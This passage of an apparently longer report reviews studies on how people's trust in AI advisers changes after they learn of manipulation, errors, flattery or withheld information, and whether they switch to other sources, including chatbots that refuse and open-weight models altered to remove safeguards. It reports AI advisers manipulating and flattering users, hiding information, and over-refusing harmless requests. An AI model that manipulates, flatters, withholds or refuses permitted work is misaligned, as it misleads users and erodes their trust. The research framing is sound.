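After these ratings, Smith and colleagues told everyone that the AI had been manipulating them and what it had been trying to achieve. People in the ordinary chat learned of the deception only then, after they had taken the AI's advice and formed an opinion of it.

| Rating of the advice (out of 7) | Ordinary chat: before debriefing | Ordinary chat: after | With warnings: before debriefing | With warnings: after |
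|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Would act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Both groups thought less of the advice once they knew the AI's goal. But even then, people who had found out only at the end rated the advice more highly than people who had seen warnings during the chat.

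Participants may have been reluctant to contradict ratings they had given a few minutes earlier. The warnings had also pointed to particular phrases, while the debriefing described the AI's aim only in general terms. Someone could therefore accept that the AI was manipulative and still think a certain tip was sound. Learning about the manipulation afterwards did not undo all of the AI's influence. People who later discover that a chatbot misled them may still believe some of what it told them.

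Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, before the chat and again after the debriefing.

| Agreement about AI assistants in general (out of 7) | Ordinary chat | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
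| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so one manipulative chatbot reduced trust in others too. The falls were modest, about half a point or less on most questions. All were statistically reliable except the fall in the ordinary-chat group's belief that AI assistants have users' best interests at heart, although that group did come to think AI assistants less honest. They may have blamed the researchers for the bad intentions, since the debriefing explained that the researchers had instructed the AI.

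Nobody in the study talked to an honest AI. Some people might have become warier just from spending half an hour answering questions about whether they trust AI. The researchers asked about trust immediately after the debriefing, so the effect could have faded within a week.

Outside a laboratory, people are less likely to get such warnings. DISARM's labels were accurate because the AI recorded which tactic it was about to use, and the interface took the labels from that record. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels hardly matched those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. For now, most users of a manipulative chatbot would get no warning, like the people in the ordinary chat, and no debriefing afterwards.

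### Distrusting an AI but following it anyway

People who say they distrust an adviser may still follow its advice. Even in the DISARM study, the warnings lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than their stated willingness to act on what it said. The gap is much wider in four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

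The first experiment, with 123 students, went like this:

1. Each student answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, choosing between two answers and stating how confident they were.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an AI adviser. For some students the adviser argued for the right answer every time, for some it did so half the time, and for some it never did.
3. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and learned which one was correct.
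4. They then discussed a fifth question, one they had been unsure about. The adviser always disagreed with their original answer.

Students with the unhelpful adviser saw it argue for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. On the fifth, it still persuaded 61% of them, reliably more than the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance given how unsure they were.

These students did not rate the adviser highly. Asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 from students whose adviser had been right. They also knew that it was often wrong, rating the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7. (Jones and colleagues compared different groups at the end of the experiment, so these figures show lower trust in the unhelpful adviser, not a fall over time.)

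Later experiments changed two things: whether participants learned the correct answers as they went along, and how sure they were about the final question.

| Experiment | Learned the correct answers along the way? | Final question | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 61% |
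| 2 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One they were sure about, and right | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | One they were sure about, and right | 38% | 48% |

In the second experiment, students did not learn the correct answers until it was over, and the unhelpful adviser was about as persuasive as the helpful one. They rated the unhelpful adviser's errors as more frequent (4.0 compared with 3.0), but this suspicion made no detectable difference to whether they followed its advice.

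The third experiment is more encouraging. Among participants who knew the answer and had watched the adviser fail four times, 21% gave in, which was not reliably more than chance would produce. So people can resist an AI they have reason to distrust, at least when they have knowledge of their own.

This may explain why the DISARM warnings reduced the AI's influence so much more than a record of failure did in the first experiment. The DISARM participants discussed topics that most people can judge from their own experience, such as overwork and whether to trust companies with their data. They also learned what was wrong with particular replies as they read them. A student who doesn't understand a physics problem at all can distrust the adviser and still find its explanation better than nothing.

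A user who discovers that a chatbot softened an answer about her illness could therefore give it a terrible rating and still follow its next advice about her tablets. A company would miss this loss of trust if it tracked only how often people took its chatbot's advice. Researchers who relied on ratings alone would overestimate how much people's behaviour had changed.

### Whether an AI has more to lose than a person

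In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They did not tell participants which kind they were talking to, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. Everyone learned the correct answers during the experiment.

The AI, GPT-5, was more persuasive overall, winning agreement in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. Its persuasiveness also depended more on how often it had been right. On the last question, 90% of participants followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference.

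Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and fall as people see mistakes, rather than build as the systems prove reliable. If the same is true of omissions, an AI caught withholding information might lose more trust than a human adviser would, because people relied on it more to begin with. But a softened answer might suggest only that the adviser is unreliable about bad news, whereas an error about physics shows that it is unreliable about physics.

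Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students rated it almost equally likely that the unhelpful adviser had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had in fact told it to argue for wrong answers.

Someone who finds a gap in a chatbot's answer will have the same difficulty. If the answer left out a drug's worst side effect, the omission may have been meant to spare them, or the chatbot may have lacked the information. Programmers had this problem with Claude in November, when some mistook ordinary faults for sabotage. It is equally possible to mistake deliberate withholding for a fault, and a company whose chatbot withholds information could benefit from that mistake.

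### Flattery

Like a manager who softens feedback, an AI that flatters people tells them something pleasant whether or not they have earned it. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from their experiments. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high as when it didn't, after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. For example, if advisers that didn't flatter persuaded 70% of people, those that did would persuade about 85%.

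This is a correlation, because nobody assigned the flattery at random. The AI may have been more complimentary to people who already seemed open to its argument. The result also concerns persuasion, so it doesn't show that people trusted the flattering adviser more or gave it higher ratings. Jones and colleagues used two models. On the same questions, the older one, GPT-4.5, flattered people in 40% of conversations, and the newer one, GPT-5, did so in 8%.

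Smith and colleagues raise a longer-term concern, citing research by Cheng and colleagues (2025) on AI systems that tell people what they want to hear. Such answers can reinforce people's existing views and may make them more dependent on AI advice. Someone who depends on an AI system might find it harder to stop using it after discovering that its praise was empty. DISARM labelled flattery along with 16 other tactics, so its results can't show how people react to learning about flattery alone.

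### The missing comparison

In the first of these papers, people rated vague answers before anyone told them what was missing. In the second, they learned the truth about an AI that was meant to harm them. In the third, they learned that an AI had been wrong. An experiment on how people's trust changes when they discover a protective omission would need an AI that leaves something out to spare users, and it would have to tell some of them what was left out.

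Feedback on a short story would be a suitable test because writers care about it but won't be harmed much by it. Each participant would submit a story with a weak ending, and the researchers would randomly assign participants to one of six groups.

| Group | The AI's first feedback | What the writer learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Criticises the ending | Nothing new |
| Undiscovered | Doesn't mention the ending | Nothing until the study is over |
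| Discovered | Doesn't mention the ending | The ending is weak, and the AI kept quiet to spare their feelings |
| Announced | Says it is holding back its harshest criticism | The ending is weak, and this was the criticism |
| Missed | Doesn't mention the ending | The ending is weak, and the AI hadn't noticed |
| Self-serving | Doesn't mention the ending | The ending is weak, and the AI kept quiet so that they would go on using it |

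Comparing the "frank" and "undiscovered" groups would show how much goodwill an omission creates while it stays hidden, which is roughly what Zheng and colleagues measured. Comparing "discovered" with "missed" would separate the effect of concealment from the effect of the bad news, because both groups hear late that their ending doesn't work. The AI would presumably seem less competent in the "missed" group and less honest in the "discovered" one, so the researchers would need to ask about ability, benevolence and integrity separately. The "announced" group would show whether a warning at the time prevents the damage or only makes it happen sooner. The "self-serving" group would show how much a kind motive helps.

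Jones and colleagues' results show why ratings alone would not be enough. The AI should then praise the story's opening and suggest a change to the middle, so the researchers could see whether writers believed the praise and made the change. The researchers could also invite everyone to submit another story a month later, to the same AI or a different one.

The experiment would need about 540 people, not many more than took part in either of the first two studies. With about 90 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if discovering a protective omission lowered trust in the AI's intentions by half as much as the DISARM warnings did. Applying the results to medicine would be harder, because no ethics committee is likely to let a chatbot withhold a real cancer prognosis to study the patient's reaction.

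## Whether people turn to sources that withhold less

It is easy to assume that withholding defeats itself because people who discover it will go to someone who tells them more. The woman whose doctor hid her scan result could see another doctor, join a patients' forum or ask a chatbot. But she has to get through several steps before she comes to rely on a new source:

1. She notices, or at least suspects, that her doctor held something back.
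2. She wants the missing information.
3. She knows of another source that might have it.
4. She can reach that source, which may take money, time or skill.
5. She keeps using it after her first question.

Most people may never switch, even if no single step is very hard. If 70% of the people who reach each step complete it (an invented figure), only about 17% complete all five. Distrust of her doctor might make the woman keener to look elsewhere, but she would still have to find another specialist and pay for the appointment.

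Internet censorship in China is a useful test of these steps because researchers have recorded what people did, not just what they said they would do. The government blocks many foreign websites, but people can reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a computer abroad.

### An app that disappeared overnight

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, counted the people who posted on Instagram with a location tag in mainland China. In their sample, the daily average fell from 6,368 people before the block to 3,376 after it, so about 53% stayed, which required a VPN.

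Many people evidently got a VPN the day China blocked Instagram. VPN Express rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the 6th. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people bypassed the block to keep using Instagram, although this depends on rough assumptions about how many users tag their location. Those who kept using it had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, so they probably had more to lose.

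A VPN also gives access to other blocked sites. The number of people in China joining Twitter jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, though the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Most of the newcomers weren't looking for politics, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport. But by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

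Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, which had the protests but no block, and this suggests that the protests alone did not send people to Twitter.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" and distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost nearly half its users in China, so the block did not make it more attractive. The people who stayed may have just wanted to keep sharing photographs with their friends, without being angry with the government or trusting it any less. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about distrust, though it is good evidence that people will go to some trouble to replace something they miss.

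Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when censorship is sudden, what people lose is hard to replace, and they are unlikely to be punished for getting round it. The government had slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, so users may have drifted away without ever looking for a VPN. Hobbs and Roberts also cite research by Roberts showing that small obstacles can greatly reduce how much information people consume, particularly when they don't notice the censorship. A softened prognosis is more like the gradual slowing of Google than the sudden loss of Instagram.

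### Free access that few students used

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can reach uncensored sources but haven't just lost anything. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to a tool for getting round the blocks. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

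Nearly half of the students given a tool to bypass internet censorship in China never used it. Among those who received the tool without further encouragement, fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for four months. They sent newsletters introducing foreign news sites, then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students went from spending almost no time on that site to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to continue.

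Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be. They came to value and trust it only after reading it for a while. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

In the survey before the experiment, about 69% of these students said they did not trust China's central government, yet few of those who got free access looked for news the government had blocked. They may have distrusted the government and still thought the news they already read was good enough.

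The experiment probably understates demand among students in general, because Chen and Yang didn't give the tool to the 331 students who already used something similar. Those students were presumably the keenest to read blocked sites.

In April 2016, some students who already had a tool for reaching blocked sites realised that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of Chinese leaders, and they spent significantly more time reading it. They could already get to the magazine and knew where to find it, so discovering the block only had to make them curious.

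Knowledge also spread only modestly between roommates. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

The Instagram users and the Beijing students behaved differently partly because the Instagram users knew exactly what they were missing. A patient who has never suspected her doctor of withholding anything is more like the students. She could get a second opinion, but she wouldn't have a particular question to ask.

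### Looking for news in a crisis

People may also become more interested in missing information when they suddenly need it. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that more people got around China's internet censorship during the first Covid-19 outbreak, and that those who did also read about unrelated subjects the government had long censored.

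UCLA Luskin, a school of public affairs, reports that the number of accounts using Twitter from China rose by 10% in the long term. Chinese-language accounts also gained more followers than the researchers would have expected from the trend in Hong Kong. The extra growth was 31% for international news agencies, 42% for citizen journalists and 28% for activists.

Hong Kong was not under lockdown at the time, so some of the difference could reflect boredom among people stuck at home, who had more time to install a VPN. But accounts posting pornography, which China also bans, grew by only 8% more than expected. That figure would probably have been higher if people had just been looking for something to do.

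These results suggest that frightened people are more likely to look for other information than comfortable ones. The woman with the scan might never question "the scan was clear" while she feels well, but spend a night reading about lung cancer after she coughs up blood. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the new users trusted the government less, so need alone could explain their behaviour.

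### Why censorship is an imperfect comparison

A government that blocks news of a protest is mostly protecting itself, so citizens have less reason to forgive it than a patient has to forgive a doctor who withheld bad news to let her enjoy a wedding. Evidence from censorship would therefore be a poor guide to how many patients leave their doctors, and would probably overestimate the number.

A blocked website is also obvious to anyone who tries to open it. In that respect, the Instagram block was more like a chatbot's refusal than a softened diagnosis, which a patient might not recognize as softened until reading their file a month later.

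Censored news is usually available in full elsewhere, and anyone with a VPN can read it. But a patient's scan result may exist only in her hospital's records. She can use a medical website to look up what a shadow on the lung often means, though not to find out whether she has one. She may also need treatment from the doctor who misled her, whereas someone who reads the *New York Times* can keep using Chinese websites for everything else.

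Switching sources can be easier with AI than in medicine or under censorship. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answer can paste the same question into another within a minute, without a referral or a VPN. The most likely obstacles are failing to notice that something is missing and not caring enough to ask again.

### Patients who looked elsewhere before they knew

Suspicion is enough to send some patients to another source before they discover a deception. Sherri Groveman, the lawyer with androgen insensitivity, already doubted her doctors when she went to the medical library. The Japanese men with liver cancer turned to the interviewer when they only suspected what was wrong.

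Any link between distrust and online searching is hard to interpret. A patient may search because she distrusts her doctor, or what she finds may cause the distrust. Serious illness could also cause both, which would produce a link even if distrust had no effect on searching.

| Patients | Number who distrust their doctor | Number who trust their doctor | Share of each group who search online |
|---|---|---|---|
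| 100 with a mild illness | 20 | 80 | 30% |
| 100 with a serious illness | 60 | 40 | 80% |

Overall, about 68% of the distrustful patients search online, compared with 47% of the trusting ones. If a survey didn't account for how ill the patients were, distrust would look like the reason for this difference.

A patient may also be dissatisfied for reasons other than withheld information, such as a seven-minute appointment in which she forgot half her questions. If she looks up the answers and takes them to her next appointment, she is adding to what her doctor told her rather than replacing him. A survey that measures only whether patients use the internet can't distinguish her from someone who has given up on doctors.

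Many people in Massachusetts avoided the doctor or facility involved in a medical error, but they didn't necessarily find a more open one. The interviewer whom the Japanese men preferred was also withholding their diagnosis.

### What people do when a chatbot refuses

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured what people do right after a chatbot openly refuses a request. Chatbots' replies vary partly by chance, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation to compare users who got a refusal with users who got an answer, mostly for requests that an automatic filter rated as somewhat risky. The data came from two collections of real conversations and covered 15 models.

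Thirteen of the comparisons were precise enough to be useful. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it made no detectable difference.

Simply comparing users who were refused with those who weren't would often have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

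In a sample of riskier conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. A refusal from GPT-4o reduced further messages by 7.6 points among ordinary users but by 2.9 points in a riskier sample.

People who stop writing may have switched to another assistant, asked a friend, or lost interest, and these logs don't record which. The conversations also come from research platforms, whose users Kireyev describes as mostly enthusiasts and testers, and many of the models are several years old.

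Two earlier studies that Kireyev cites come closer to measuring whether people switch. Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers side by side. A chatbot's share of wins fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds, but Pasch did not adjust for differences between the requests. Users also saw both answers together, so they didn't have to look for an alternative. Li and colleagues (2020) found that about 45% of long-term departures from a banking chatbot came after a single failed exchange. In those exchanges, though, the chatbot was mostly unable to help rather than unwilling, and some of the customers may have been about to leave anyway.

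App ratings and complaints are weaker evidence that people switch. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a critical blog post, says that the rating of Google's Gemini app fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after an update in August. Users on Google's forums complained that the app had begun refusing harmless requests, including ordinary fiction and a question about converting a document. The blog took the ratings from an app-tracking site, and the reviewers may have had other complaints about the update. A low rating also doesn't show that the user stopped using the app.

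### How many people use models altered to refuse less

People who want fewer refusals can use an altered open-weight model. An open-weight model's developer publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Some people publish versions they have changed to refuse less.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and found 8,608 collections of files that appeared to contain altered models. Those with download figures had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total by September 2025. For comparison, one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads on its own.

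Downloads don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone sets up the same model on another machine, and an enthusiast may try dozens of models in a month. If the average user accounted for five of these downloads, there would be about 8.6 million users, and if the average were 50, fewer than 900,000. Either figure is small beside ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users. Both may be too low, because Hugging Face had no download figures for about 10% of the altered models and people can get copies elsewhere.

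The count may also include some models that nobody altered to remove safeguards. Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" as well as words such as "uncensored", and a model might have the "roleplay" label just because it is meant for writing fiction.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, but the count measures supply, not use.

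Finding out why people use these models is harder still. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that the models run on people's own computers, so developers can't see what anyone asks. The evidence about users is therefore mostly anecdotal. Several people on X, for example, said they had used altered models to make pornography. Ordinary assistants openly refuse to produce it, so these users' choice has little to do with discovering that an assistant had deceived them.

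Hardware probably stops some people too. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models online. Most people who want one therefore have to run it themselves. Many of the altered models are small enough for a home computer, but someone who just wants a frank answer about her test results may not want to install anything.

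### Leaving over a refusal and leaving after a discovery

A user who gets a refusal knows her question is unanswered. If she needs the answer that day, she has a reason to try another assistant. She can still trust everything else the first one told her, so she may return to it for her next question.

Discovering a hidden omission is different because the discovery often supplies the missing information. Once the woman reads the radiologist's report, she knows about the shadow and doesn't need another doctor to tell her about it. She does need a way to check what her own doctor says next, but she may be able to get one without leaving him. Similarly, the developers who asked Google's Neon to check Claude's code got a second opinion without necessarily giving up Claude.

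Secretly withholding information probably loses a company fewer users at first than openly refusing to answer, since people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred vague answers to refusals. But if users learn about it, as with Fable 5, even those whose answers were complete can be put off. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant has a million users and a safeguard affects 1,000 of them. If visible refusals drive away 10% of those affected, the company loses 100 users. If the company hides the safeguard and all its users later find out, it loses the same number even if only one in 10,000 leaves.

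Kireyev's figures can't supply the second half of that calculation, because everyone in those comparisons could see the refusal. The download counts can't supply it either, because they don't distinguish people who switched after learning about a hidden safeguard from people who wanted to write a violent story.

### What people gain and lose by moving

People who move to a less restricted model will probably get more answers. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary models with 19.2%. A less restricted model may be very useful to someone with a legitimate question that an ordinary assistant refuses, such as a novelist researching a murder.

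A model that refuses less doesn't necessarily give more candid answers. Refusing to answer, leaving something out and flattering the user are separate behaviors, and a model can stop doing the first while still doing the others. A model altered to refuse less might agree to review a poor short story and still call it wonderful. It might also answer a question that it should have declined for lack of information.

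Sokhansanj tested whether the models complied, not whether their answers were true. Earlier research cited in the paper found that removing safeguards did not greatly reduce models' scores on general tests. But people often compress models to fit on their own computers, which can make them less accurate. The most common size among the altered models was about 8 billion parameters, and models that small usually know less than the large ones behind the main commercial assistants. A patient who leaves an assistant because it softened her survival rate could therefore switch to one that is blunt but gives her the wrong figure.

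Privacy helps some users. A person who is ashamed of a question, or afraid that a company will keep it, may ask a model on her own computer something she would never type into ChatGPT. But if she is in danger, nobody else will know. OpenAI's rerouting could at least send a suicidal user's message to a safer model. A model running on a laptop has no such system unless someone adds one, and an altered model is more likely to answer if she asks for dangerous information. Sokhansanj found that altered models complied more often even with requests whose answers could lead to physical harm.

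She has options besides a cautious assistant and an altered one. For a question about her own scan, another doctor who can read the images will be more useful than any chatbot. The women with androgen insensitivity found that other patients could offer experience and company that their doctors couldn't. But a new source can also withhold things, and she will find that as hard to notice as she did the first time.
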